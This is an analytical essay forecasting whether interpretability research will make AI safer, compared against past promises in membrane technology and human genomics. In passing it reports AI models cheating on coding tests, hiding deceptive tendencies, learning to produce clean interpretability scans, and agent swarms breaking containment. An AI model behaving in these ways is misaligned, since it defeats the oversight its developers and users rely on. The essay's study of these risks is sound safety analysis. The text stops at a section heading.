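# Forecasting whether interpretability research will pay off for AI safety, using the record of past scientific promises

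## What interpretability is and what it has promised for safety

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer those workings to find out what each part does. Several large AI companies have teams working on it, as do startups, nonprofits and universities. Some people do the work out of scientific curiosity, but much of the field's support rests on the promise that looking inside AI models will one day make advanced AI safer. Anyone who funds the work or devotes a career to it for that reason is making a forecast, even if only implicitly.

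### Why a trained network is opaque

A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that rule. To make a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, engineers instead choose a general design, gather a huge body of text, and run an algorithm that gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the model's predictions. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei repeats his colleague Chris Olah's point that such systems are grown more than they are built. Amodei and Olah are co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's engineers can read every number in a model and still not know why it produced one word rather than another.

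As a neural network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Early work on image models found some neurons that each represented a single thing, including a car detector that responded to wheel detectors firing below it. But Amodei recalls that most individual neurons in language models responded to an incoherent mix of words and concepts. His team's explanation was superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A pattern of activations that corresponds to one concept is called a feature.

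*The Story So Far*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example of a space with three activations, in which the pattern (0.8, 0, 0.35) is the "cat direction". Researchers can use such a direction in two ways.

Researchers can build a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen concept. To train one for cats, they collect activations from passages about cats and about other things, then fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. Suppose the weights match the cat direction, (0.8, 0, 0.35). The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If a sentence about a kitten produces the activations (0.7, 0.1, 0.4), its score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.4, or 0.70. A sentence about income tax that produces (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08. With a threshold of 0.4, the probe classifies both correctly.

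Or they can steer the model, which means adding or subtracting a direction in its activations to change what it does. Adding the cat direction to the tax sentence gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.35), which scores 0.84, and the model may start mentioning cats when it discusses tax. Anthropic did something very similar with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

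Real models have thousands of dimensions rather than the toy's three, but the toy is enough to show the method's limits. A probe finds only the concept that somebody thought to look for. It also reveals very little about how the model would work through a hard question in veterinary medicine, which is why *The Story So Far* rates it as a primitive lie detector at best. Steering adds some evidence about cause, since a change in behaviour shows that the direction has an effect, though the steps in between may stay unclear.

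Probes and steering are white-box methods, which inspect or alter a model's internal activity. Black-box methods use only its inputs, its outputs and its written reasoning, the "chain of thought" that many models produce before an answer. The distinction matters because black-box methods take less work and are sometimes enough. In its entry on interpretability, MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) describes how OpenAI read the chain of thought of one of its models and caught it cheating on coding tests.

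By 2025 Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features) to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at about 3% or less. Anthropic had also traced a small number of circuits by hand, though Amodei expected there to be millions. Circuits are groups of features that work in sequence. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a "Texas" feature and then an "Austin" one.

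Estimates from October 2026 are no more encouraging, although there is more debate. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a 26,000-word post by Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, who now thinks networks are more legible than researchers had assumed. One of his examples is a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cars and cats. The neuron had seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but Cammarata argues that it responds to a V shape that cars and cats share. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. That figure and Amodei's 3% measure different things, and neither has an agreed denominator, but both leave nearly all of the model unexplained.

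### The promise in its most explicit form

Amodei's essay is the best source for what was promised, because he described a specific product, an "MRI for AI", and gave dates for it. Developers would scan a finished model with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users talk it into ignoring its safeguards. They would then train the model further to correct the faults and scan it again, as a doctor might rescan a patient after prescribing a drug. Amodei also hoped that banks might be able to use AI in mortgage decisions, where the law requires an explanation, and that philosophers would have better evidence on whether AI systems are sentient.

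The main reason to look inside a model, even though testing its behavior is much easier, is that the model might be deceptive. Amodei writes that questioning a model about its intentions is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers might be informative, but nobody would rely on them. He wants an interpretability scan to serve as an independent check, so he warns developers not to train production models directly on its results, because a model trained that way might learn to produce clean scans.

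The essay contains two dates that are easy to confuse. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's personal bet, which he said he would make "strongly", was that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Because companies set goals they half expect to miss, it seems fairer to judge Amodei's forecasting by the bet. The 2027 goal also has a measurement problem, because "most" is a fraction and nobody knows how many problems a real model has.

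Researchers can get round this by planting the problems themselves. Amodei describes an exercise in which a "red team" at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, for instance a habit of exploiting a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. He offers this as a start on closing the gap he admits exists between "abstract theory" and "practical value". It is a modest start, since we can't tell from his account whether those teams would have succeeded without the tools.

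Amodei also has a financial interest in his forecast. He is chief executive of a company that does this research, and he uses the same essay to advertise jobs on its interpretability team. He writes that Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries that put a premium on explanations. The financial stakes have since become more public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November for a sale of shares, lists him as chief executive, co-founder and director. Writing about an essay he published that January, Fortune (2026) noted that many of the steps Anthropic had taken against catastrophic risk also made its models more reliable and controllable, which business customers want anyway. Fortune's writer did not accuse him of insincerity, and people can believe a forecast while profiting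 from it. A chief executive also sees results before outsiders do, so his bet on interpretability provides some information, but it can't replace evidence from people with less to gain.

### Diagnosis, detection and assurance

Comparing interpretability to a medical scanner doesn't distinguish between several things that "safer" might mean. Doctors scan patients to explain a pain they already have, to look for problems in people who feel fine, and sometimes to reassure a patient that nothing is wrong. The corresponding payoffs for AI are diagnosis, detection and assurance, in rising order of difficulty.

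Diagnosis means explaining a known problem. Suppose users complain that a model praises terrible business plans. Researchers can compare its activations when it flatters and when it doesn't, pick out a suspect feature, turn that feature down and see whether the flattery stops. The bad behaviour tells them where to look and also whether they were right. (Amodei uses "diagnose" more broadly, for the whole business of scanning.)

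Detection means finding unknown problems. For example, a routine scan of a model that nobody has complained about might turn up a feature that activates whenever the input suggests that no one will check the model's work. The blue teams' task fell somewhere between detection and diagnosis, because they knew there was a fault but not what it was.

A tool that is good at diagnosis may still be poor at detection. For example, a probe that flags 99% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would be excellent for diagnosis, because researchers start with conversations they already know are bad. But if it were run on a million ordinary conversations, ten of them deceptive, it would probably flag all ten along with about 10,000 honest ones. Detection would also miss features that nobody has mapped, because there are no probes for them.

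Assurance means justifying confidence that serious problems are absent. A company about to let a model run part of a power grid, for example, would want good reason to believe that the model isn't disposed to sabotage it. How much a clean scan should reassure the company depends on how often the scan misses faults. Suppose the company starts with a 20% suspicion that the model has a serious hidden fault, and the scan catches most such faults, say 60%, and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9%, which is a real improvement but still far too high for a power grid. To get the chance below 1%, the scan would have to catch about 96% of faults. The company would also have to know that this rate holds for faults that arise on their own in training, which may be harder to find than the ones a red team plants.

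Read literally, Anthropic's 2027 goal is about detection. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei also hopes that developers might "systematically block all jailbreaks" and set bounds on the range of errors a model can make. Both would be forms of assurance, which goes beyond detection, so Anthropic could meet the 2027 goal in full without achieving either.

### Why the bet has a deadline

Delay matters more for interpretability than for a technology like batteries, which would still be useful ten years late. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If the scanner arrives between 2030 and 2035, as he bets, that could be three to nine years after the first systems that most need scanning. He proposes export controls on chips partly to gain time, but the one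 or two years he expects from them would not cover the gap. Only the 2027 goal comes close to fitting this schedule.

Part of the loss is that people will already have made the big decisions. Amodei expects such systems to be central to the economy and to national security, and withdrawing a system a country depends on is much harder than holding it back beforehand. He also thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous, if it is. Such evidence is most useful while governments and companies are still deciding how fast to go. Problems have also arisen before the tools are ready. *Media Monitor* mentions a summer of revelations in 2026 about swarms of AI agents that had broken containment and disrupted the public internet, often without their makers' knowledge.

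Amodei himself says the race is not all-or-nothing, since each advance lets researchers see a bit more, and a tool that misses one generation of models may still be in time for the next. Very powerful systems could also take longer to arrive than he feared. Still, the chance that interpretability works can be very different from the chance that it works in time, and most of the safety case depends on the latter. For example, someone might give a 70% chance that an MRI for AI exists by 2035 but only a 20% chance that it exists before the systems that make it necessary.

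### Who else took up the promise

The US government published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, three months after Amodei's essay, and one of its headings calls for investment in breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness. In the full text (reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), officials concede that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. They recommend a development programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and want interpretability among the priorities of the next national research plan. They worry that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, so their motive, which differs somewhat from Amodei's, is largely to deploy AI in more places. As Breaking Defense pointed out, the plan is not an executive order and only recommends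 actions.

Policy advocates adopted the field's vocabulary as well as its aim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* describes the most advanced systems as "black boxes" and repeats Olah's point that they are grown more than built. Specialists state the promise more carefully. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, describes the prospect of "greater assurance" over the behaviour of AI systems, which is the hardest payoff to achieve, but adds that the methods need conceptual and practical improvements before they can deliver many of the benefits.

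On 12 January 2026, MIT Technology Review (2026) included mechanistic interpretability in its list of ten breakthrough technologies, which it presented as its team's "most informed predictions" about where technology is going. The list gives a time estimate for each technology, such as "Now" for interpretability and "3 to 5 years" for sodium-ion batteries, which are already in some cars. The interpretability entry describes techniques that give researchers a glimpse inside models, not safety benefits that have already arrived, and it ends by calling the field "split" on how far those techniques can go.

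## Membrane technology and how a promise becomes a research agenda

Amodei published his essay in April 2025, and within nine months interpretability appeared in a US government plan and on a magazine's list of breakthroughs. Promises about technology often spread like this before anyone knows whether they will come true. Sociologists have studied how this happens, and one of their early cases was the membrane, a thin barrier that lets some molecules through and blocks others.

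### From promise to requirement

Van Lente's thesis *Promising technology* (University of Twente, 1993) followed technological promises at three scales. The smallest was a single project at the chemical company Akzo, where expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. The middle case was membrane technology, where a whole community formed around a technology that was still only a possibility. The largest was the worldwide race to build high-definition television. Van Lente argued that in all three cases people had turned promises into requirements. He developed these ideas further with his colleague Arie Rip.

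Suppose an engineer tells a conference that membranes will replace distillation in chemical plants. The idea is attractive because distillation separates liquids by boiling them, which takes a lot of energy. At first, nobody has to act on the claim. But once enough people have repeated it, the research director of a rival company has to explain to the board why the company has no membrane project, even if the director thinks the engineer is wrong.

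People who take the promise seriously then work out what it would take to come true. Membranes clog, for instance, so someone has to find a way to keep them clean. Problems like this make up an agenda that people who previously had little reason to talk to each other, such as specialists in kidney dialysis and specialists in desalination, can share.

Eventually the agenda becomes a requirement. A chemist who wants money to study clogging no longer has to argue that membranes will replace distillation, because the funder already agrees that clogging needs a solution. The funder can also ask why nobody has found one. Governments and universities set up programmes and posts, and publishers start journals (the *Journal of Membrane Science* dates from 1976). The people who fill the new posts have good reason to make the next promises and are well placed to do so.

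Van Lente and Rip called expectations "prospective structures to be filled by agency". *The Future as Practice* (Alvial-Palavicino, 2015) explains the phrase while reviewing this research. Roughly, a promise describes roles, such as supplier, funder and customer, before there is anything to supply, and people then take on those roles. The arrangement is less stable than an established industry and can collapse if people stop believing in it.

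Nobody has to show at any point in this sequence that membranes can do what was promised. This is a problem for forecasters, because a new programme or journal looks like progress. US officials helped move interpretability from promise to agenda when they recommended making it one of the priorities of the next national research plan, but they could have done the same for a promise that was going to fail.

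### What membranes delivered

Membrane technology shows that a field can start out as mostly talk and still become widely useful. Reverse osmosis, which forces salt water through a membrane under pressure, now produces most of the world's desalinated water and supplies drinking water to millions of people. Dairies use membranes to concentrate milk proteins, and chlorine manufacturers use them in place of an older mercury-based process.

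Refineries and most large chemical plants still use distillation. Whether membranes fulfilled their promise therefore depends on whether the prediction was that they would become an important industrial technology, which they did, or that they would replace distillation, which they so far have not.

Membrane technology also had a working product early on. In 1965, a reverse osmosis plant was already supplying drinking water to the small town of Coalinga, California, more than a decade before the field had its own journal. The later promises were about extending something that worked, which is safer than promising a product nobody has built.

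### What expectations do before the technology arrives

The sociology of expectations is the study of how statements about a technology's future shape funding, agendas and results in the present. In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), Borup, Brown and colleagues defined expectations as "real time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". The phrase "real time" matters because a claim about 2035 can lead people to hire staff or turn down other projects in 2026. In *Forceful Futures* (2000), van Lente wrote that promises can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

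Alvial-Palavicino writes that expectations do not materialise in most cases, but still strongly affect how a field develops. This claim is based on historical studies rather than a count of promises, so it gives forecasters a reason for caution but no base rate.

Getting a base rate is hard because people don't reliably remember what they used to expect. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes a common tendency to redefine old expectations to fit how things turned out. People also forget how easily a successful product could have failed. If we ask a field's veterans whether it kept its promises, they may answer about promises they have since revised, so it is much safer to find the original documents.

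Brown and Michael's own evidence comes from interviews and focus groups about transplanting animal organs into people. In the early 1990s many specialists thought such transplants were close, but by the time of the interviews they found their earlier optimism hard to explain. One researcher recalled heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig's heart at fifty.

The interviewees largely agreed about this past but drew different lessons from it. When asked about stem cells, then the exciting new field, a kidney surgeon who had worked on pig organs expected fewer obstacles, reasoning that putting a pig's kidney into a person goes against basic biology, whereas stem cells are human. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, where Dolly the sheep was cloned, expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls", because the lesson the researcher had taken from the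 failure was about people who need funding rather than about pigs.

Any forecast based on past cases involves a similar choice. We can explain an old disappointment by something particular to the technology, in which case it is weak evidence about the next one, or by something general about how people raise money. The first explanation is always available, because every technology is different in some way, and it is more convenient for whoever is promoting the new technology.

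### The certainty trough

Brown and Michael explain part of the disagreement with the "certainty trough", an idea from Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. MacKenzie found that uncertainty varies with people's distance from the research. Those who do the work are uncertain because they see how many things go wrong in a laboratory. People far outside, including committed opponents and backers of rival technologies, are also uncertain, but for other reasons. The most confident people are those in between, who use the results or plan to, but have not had to produce them. Their low uncertainty is the trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance.

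One objection is that scientists often make very confident claims about their own work. Brown and Michael reply that such scientists are both researchers who know about the problems and entrepreneurs who use their results to attract investment, so the same person may be cautious in the laboratory and certain in front of investors. There is some truth in this, but it makes the idea harder to test, because almost any pattern of opinion will fit if confident scientists count as entrepreneurs and cautious ones as researchers.

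The evidence is also thin. Brown and Michael call their interviews a small snapshot, and it isn't always clear how far someone is from the research. The kidney surgeon was close to the work on pig organs but further from stem cells, and was optimistic only about stem cells. That fits the trough, but it is only one person's view.

Interpretability partly fits the pattern. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, written by specialists, made more cautious claims than the policy advocates who took up the idea did. Amodei fills both of the roles Brown and Michael describe. But Cammarata, who has studied individual neurons as closely as anyone, is one of the optimists.

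The trough gives a forecaster a reason to discount the confidence of people at a middle distance from the work. A policy adviser who is sure that interpretability will work has probably got that view from researchers' public statements, without the doubts they express in private. Treating the adviser's view as independent evidence would therefore count the researchers' view twice. The people closest to the work aren't always right either, since someone who spends every day on failed experiments may be too gloomy about the field as a whole.

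The trough can also shrink. Brown and Michael found that fewer people remained certain as the problems with animal organs became widely known. Kidney patients' associations pushed hard for the technology at first, then lowered their hopes when they learned about the obstacles.

### Hype and disappointment

This pattern of excitement followed by disappointment is common, and the consultancy Gartner sells a chart of it called the "hype cycle". Expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" (unrelated to MacKenzie's trough), and then climb slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, also observes that early hype is often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes".

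This is often accurate as a description, but its circularity is a serious problem for forecasting. Brown and Michael point out the same problem in the simpler story of early optimism and later obstruction. We decide that a technology is at an early stage partly because people are excited about it, and then explain the excitement by saying that the technology is at an early stage. To avoid this, we need a measure of progress that doesn't depend on how people feel about the technology, such as the cost of a litre of desalinated water.

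The chart also ends with a recovery, which many technologies never have. If interest in interpretability collapsed in 2027, forecasters could not tell from the chart whether the field was in the trough and would recover, or was finished.

*Biomass boom or bubble*, a study of attempts to turn plant matter into gas for energy, followed expectations before, during and after the hype. It argues that expectations drive early research because the technology still performs badly. Poor early performance is therefore weak evidence of failure, since technologies that eventually work usually perform badly at first too.

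Promoters can nearly always explain why a technology disappointed. Pesch (2019) observes in *Democracy versus innovation* that they blame too little money, too much legislation, or a society that was not ready. They are sometimes right, but if nobody said in advance how much money would be enough, nobody can check that excuse, and the same people can make the next promise with their credibility intact.

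### When a forecast changes the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of whether a research field will succeed can affect the outcome, because it can change how much money the field gets.

Suppose a funder will support a field only if its chance of success is at least 30%. The chance is 50% with the money and 5% without it. A forecaster who announces 50% gets the field funded, and one who announces 5% gets it turned down, so either forecast turns out to be correct. A forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both numbers. The funder can then see that the money would raise the chance of success by 45 percentage points, which is what the decision depends on.

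Moore's law, the expectation that computing power would keep rising as its cost fell, is the best-known example of a forecast that helped to fulfil itself. Alvial-Palavicino calls it an extreme case. An association of chip companies and researchers turned the expectation into regular forecasts of what the industry would need, and suppliers planned around them. A company that assumed slower progress would have brought an outdated product to market. But the chipmakers also needed transistors that could physically keep shrinking. The association published its last roadmap in 2016, when further shrinking had become difficult and very expensive.

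Transplanting animal organs into people proved harder than researchers expected, even though the field had money, enthusiastic surgeons and a plausible plan. The plan was to give pigs human genes so that a patient's immune system would tolerate their organs, and one British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. The researchers' main target was hyperacute rejection, an immune attack that can destroy a transplanted organ within hours. They had assumed that once they solved it, pig organs would behave much like human ones, but further immune barriers remained.

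Expectations can raise the chance of success only as much as the money and effort they attract can. In the example above, the chance of success by 1996 might have been 5% without the money and 7% with it. Announcing 50% would still have brought in the investment, but as a forecast it would have been far too high.

But in 2024 surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient for the first time, and formal trials began the following year, almost three decades late. Kidney patients had told their association that stem cells had overtaken pig organs, but the pig kidney reached patients first. The surgeons relied on gene-editing methods that did not exist in the 1990s, so more money for the original plan might not have made the transplant possible much sooner. The idea was sound, but it succeeded too late for patients who needed a kidney in 1996. Interpretability also has a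 deadline, and it might not succeed until that deadline has passed.

Unlike immune systems, neural networks are built by engineers. If funders and companies wanted interpretability badly enough, they could choose designs that are easier to explain, even if those designs performed somewhat worse. Expecting interpretability to succeed can therefore do more to bring about that success than it could with pig organs. How much more depends on whether such designs can compete, which a confident forecast can't settle.

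*Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of two areas of nanotechnology, describes how broad, open-ended promises appeal to policymakers but leave companies reluctant to invest, because nobody has said what customers will want. Each company waits for another to go first. "Interpretability will make AI safer" is a similarly broad promise. With a more specific one, such as "A scan will find 90% of planted faults in a commercial model by 2028", developers would know what to build and customers would know what to ask for.

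### Lessons for formal foresight

Van Lente's account has practical consequences for formal foresight (organised attempts to look ahead, such as expert surveys, scenarios and roadmaps). Many informal predictions are already circulating when people begin these exercises. *Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations* (Konrad and Alvial Palavicino, 2016) includes some scientific articles among these predictions, since they also shape what people expect of a field.

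This makes expert opinion less independent than it looks. Suppose eight of ten experts in a survey expect reliable interpretability by 2035, but six of the eight are mainly repeating Amodei's argument. The survey then offers closer to three separate grounds for optimism than eight. Asking the experts what they have seen for themselves, and what would change their minds, would be more useful than surveying ten more.

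Once published, a forecast becomes one more expectation that people will use for their own purposes. A laboratory might quote a high number to raise money, and a rival field might quote a low one. Forecasters can't prevent this, but they can make it more difficult by stating the conditions alongside the number. "A 40% chance by 2035 if funding doubles, and 25% if it stays flat" is harder to misuse than "a 40% chance". They should also keep the original wording, and the test that will decide whether the promise came true, where nobody can edit them unnoticed.

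## Human genomics and the medicine it was to bring

Human genomics is the study of all of a person's DNA, and its promoters recorded their expectations unusually well. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA, began in 1990 with a budget of about $3 billion and a deadline of 2005. Francis Collins, the geneticist who led it in the United States, also predicted in print what medicine would be like in 2010, so we can check both the scientific and the medical predictions against their dates.

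### A doctor's appointment in 2010

In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999), a lecture given to Massachusetts doctors that May, Collins imagined a 23-year-old graduate called John who smokes a pack a day and has high cholesterol. His father died at 48, and heart attacks run in that side of the family. John sends off a cheek swab for 15 genetic tests, turns down another 10 for illnesses that nobody can yet prevent, and gets the results within a week.

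He learns that his risk of lung cancer is six times the average, which gives him a 40% chance of getting it in his lifetime. His risk of colon cancer is four times the average and his risk of coronary artery disease two and a half times, though he is less likely than most people to get prostate cancer or Alzheimer's disease. John's doctor prescribes drugs to suit his genes, and the drugs bring his heart risk down to normal. The doctor also plans yearly colonoscopies from the age of 45. Because of the lung cancer result, John joins a support group and gives up smoking.

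For any of this to happen, scientists first had to sequence the genome and then find genes with large effects on common diseases (three of the genes in John's results were hypothetical). The tests had to give the doctor information beyond John's cholesterol, smoking and family history. Effective treatments had to exist, and John had to change his habits. Only the sequencing was clearly the Human Genome Project's job.

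Collins warned in the same lecture that new drugs and gene therapies, which he considered the main benefit, would generally take many more years. The US government's Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention replied that his scenario was optimistic and that there was "little investment" in the studies it depended on.

### What had happened by 2010

The sequencing went better than planned. Collins told the doctors to expect a draft of 90% of the genome by the spring of 2000 and the full sequence by 2003. President Clinton announced the draft in June 2000, and the project declared the sequence finished in April 2003, two years before the original deadline, although some stretches couldn't be read until the 2020s. Collins had thought that people have about 80,000 genes. The real number is closer to 20,000, but the mistake hardly affected the sequencing, because the machines work just as well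 however many genes there are.

The cost of sequencing also fell, by about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009 according to Collins (2010) in *Has the revolution arrived?*, or roughly 2.6-fold a year. Moore's law, usually taken as a doubling every two years, would have given a 32-fold improvement over the decade. Several laboratories, including Collins's own, had spent an estimated $50 million looking for the cystic fibrosis gene before they found it in 1989. By 2010, he wrote, a good graduate student could do the same work in a few days.

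In the same article Collins marked his own predictions. He had kept a slide from the early days of the millennium with six of them for 2010:

- Predictive genetic tests would be available for a dozen conditions.
- Ways to reduce the risk would be available for several of these.
- Many primary-care doctors would begin to practise genetic medicine.
- Genetic testing of embryos would be widely available and fiercely debated.
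- The United States would have banned genetic discrimination.
- Access to genetic medicine would remain unequal.

He judged that all six had come true, with some caveats. But he called the consequences for clinical medicine "modest" and wrote that the Human Genome Project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals".

Both judgements can be right, because the slide is mostly about what would be available, and a company can sell a test that helps nobody. Collins took a commercial genetic test himself and found the results "rather riveting", although many of the predictions had limited medical value. His forecast about unequal access would have come true even if the field had achieved almost nothing. John's appointment sets a much harder standard, which medicine in 2010 didn't meet. *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true* (Joyner and Paneth, 2019) argues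 that medicine still hadn't met it 20 years after the lecture.

Meanwhile, the expected date had moved. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) thought that genetic prediction would reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so". Ten years after the draft genome, Collins hoped in *A genome story* for a growing list of health benefits over "the next one or two decades—or however long it takes". These aren't quite the same prediction, but the benefits seem to have been about as far away in 2010 as in 1999.

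### Why the tests disappointed

Evans, Meslin and colleagues explained the gap in *Deflating the genomic bubble* (Science, 2011). Their most important point was that the genetic variants behind common diseases typically raise a person's risk only slightly, and that even combining dozens of them told doctors little. Researchers had mostly not found genes with the large effects that John's results required.

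Small changes in risk rarely change what a doctor should do. About 1 person in 1,000 develops Crohn's disease, and a test showing that someone's risk is 1 in 500 gives a doctor little to act on. With common illnesses such as heart disease, everyone's risk is high enough that the same advice is worth giving to all of them, so a doctor in 1999 could already have told John to stop smoking without a genetic test.

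Evans and colleagues also found little evidence that people who learn of a genetic risk make lasting changes to their diet or exercise. If genetic results did change behaviour, they could make it worse, since about as many people would get good news as bad. John, for example, might have kept smoking if his test had shown a low risk of lung cancer. Finally, many plausible treatments fail when doctors test them properly, so even a sound genetic discovery might not lead to a treatment that works.

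Some of the discoveries weren't sound. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, describes an "osteoporosis gene" that made the cover of Nature in 1994. Its discoverers had studied a few hundred people and thought the gene explained 75% of the genetic variation in bone density. Other scientists cited the paper more than 1,000 times and published over 100 studies trying to replicate it, and some pooled analyses supported it. Then a study about 100 times larger than the original found the gene explained less than 1%. A forecaster who counted papers and citations would have thought the field was doing very well.

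Evans and colleagues blamed the hype on researchers who need funding and jobs, companies with tests to sell, governments that want economic growth, and the press. Evans told the Canadian medical journal CMAJ that these interests can inflate a bubble "without any intent to be nefarious". The critics also had interests, since they wanted funders to shift towards research on changing behaviour and one of the four was a health psychologist. Their suggestion may still have been right, because smoking, drinking, overeating and inactivity cause so much illness.

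They also forecast better diagnosis of single-gene disorders fairly soon, genetic guidance for some carefully selected drugs, and new treatments only after a long wait. These forecasts were much more accurate about the next decade than John's appointment was.

### What the expectations did in the meantime

Companies and governments had been acting on the larger promises for years. In *The Drugs Don't Work* (2003), Adam Hedgecoe and Paul Martin described competing visions of pharmacogenetics, the attempt to match drugs to people's genes. These included making existing drugs safer and helping companies develop new ones. They argued that such visions were shaping research and business before there was much to sell, and that ethicists contributed, since debating a technology's consequences makes it easier to assume that the technology is coming. Collins's examples in 1999 included tacrine, an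 Alzheimer's drug that seemed to work less well in people with a certain gene variant. Doctors never used that finding much, and the drug later left the US market.

*The Myth of the Biotech Revolution* (Nightingale and Martin, 2004) compared several measures of the wider industry's output with its spending on research and development, and found that output had not kept pace. Nightingale and Martin argued that biotechnology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as earlier technologies had, and that policies that assumed a revolution needed rethinking. Slow progress could still bring large benefits eventually, but it makes any near-term forecast look doubtful.

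Some people who believed the promises lost money. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, describes how the Icelandic government encouraged citizens to buy shares in deCODE, a company that planned to find disease genes using the population's health records and DNA. The shares then lost more than 90% of their value. The company went bankrupt in 2009, although its scientists continued to make important discoveries and the drug company Amgen bought it in 2012. For a forecaster, deCODE's contributions to genetics and the losses of many Icelandic investors are separate outcomes.

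Brown also mentions a 2003 British government paper which suggested that regulators might license gene therapies within five to ten years. European regulators licensed one, Glybera, in 2012, so the prediction came true. Glybera treated a very rare disorder of fat metabolism and cost about a million euros. It had one commercial patient before its maker gave up the licence in 2017. A forecast of benefits therefore has to estimate how many patients will be treated, as well as whether a therapy will be licensed.

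### What arrived later

In 2010 Collins expected the price of sequencing a genome to fall below $1,000 within three to five years. The equipment maker Illumina announced in 2014 that its new system could reach that price, for customers who bought ten machines. By the US genome institute's accounting, which includes more of the costs, the price fell below $1,000 around 2019 and was close to $500 by 2022. The forecast was therefore either on time or several years late, depending on which costs are counted.

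Cheap sequencing transformed the diagnosis of rare diseases. In a pilot of England's 100,000 Genomes Project, published in 2021, doctors found a diagnosis for about a quarter of the families they tested, and many of the families had been searching for years. The result immediately affected care for about a quarter of those diagnosed. The others still gained an explanation and better information for planning a family, but Evans and colleagues had warned that a diagnosis without an effective treatment fulfills the hope only in part.

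Genomics also led to a new kind of cholesterol drug, though not the kind that Collins had imagined for John. In 2003 researchers traced very high cholesterol in some French families to a gene called PCSK9. Its protein destroys the receptors that the liver uses to clear cholesterol from the blood. Other researchers found that people whose copies of the gene didn't work had low cholesterol, few heart attacks and no obvious ill effects. These findings led companies to develop antibodies that block the protein, and US regulators approved the first two in 2015. Most patients who take them don't need a genetic test, because blocking the protein also lowers cholesterol in people without unusual versions of the gene.

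Something similar happened with sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Its cause had been known since the 1950s. In 2007 and 2008, scans of many people's genomes pointed to a gene, BCL11A, that switches off the form of haemoglobin babies make before birth. British regulators approved the first gene-editing therapy, Casgevy, in November 2023. It reduces the gene's activity in a patient's own blood stem cells, so that the patient makes this form of haemoglobin again. Casgevy relies on CRISPR, an editing method developed only in 2012. It can end years of severe pain, but patients need chemotherapy first, and the US list price is $2.2 million.

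Eric Minikel and colleagues measured the wider effect on drug development in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Nature, 2024). They checked thousands of pairs of drug targets and diseases to see whether human genetics linked the two. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from early human trials to approval. If an unsupported drug has an 8% chance, a supported one would have about 21%, so most would still fail. The study compared past programmes rather than running an experiment, and companies may also treat genetically supported drugs differently in other ways. The advantage hardly depended on how strongly the genetic variant affected the disease, so a variant can be nearly useless for predicting who will fall ill and still identify a good drug target. Collins's critics were right to think this possible, and John's appointment left it out.

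In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a dangerous metabolic disorder with a gene-editing drug that researchers had designed in about six months for his particular mutation. A year later, though, a primary-care doctor seeing someone like John would still start with a blood test, a blood pressure reading and questions about his father.

### How often a promising finding reaches patients

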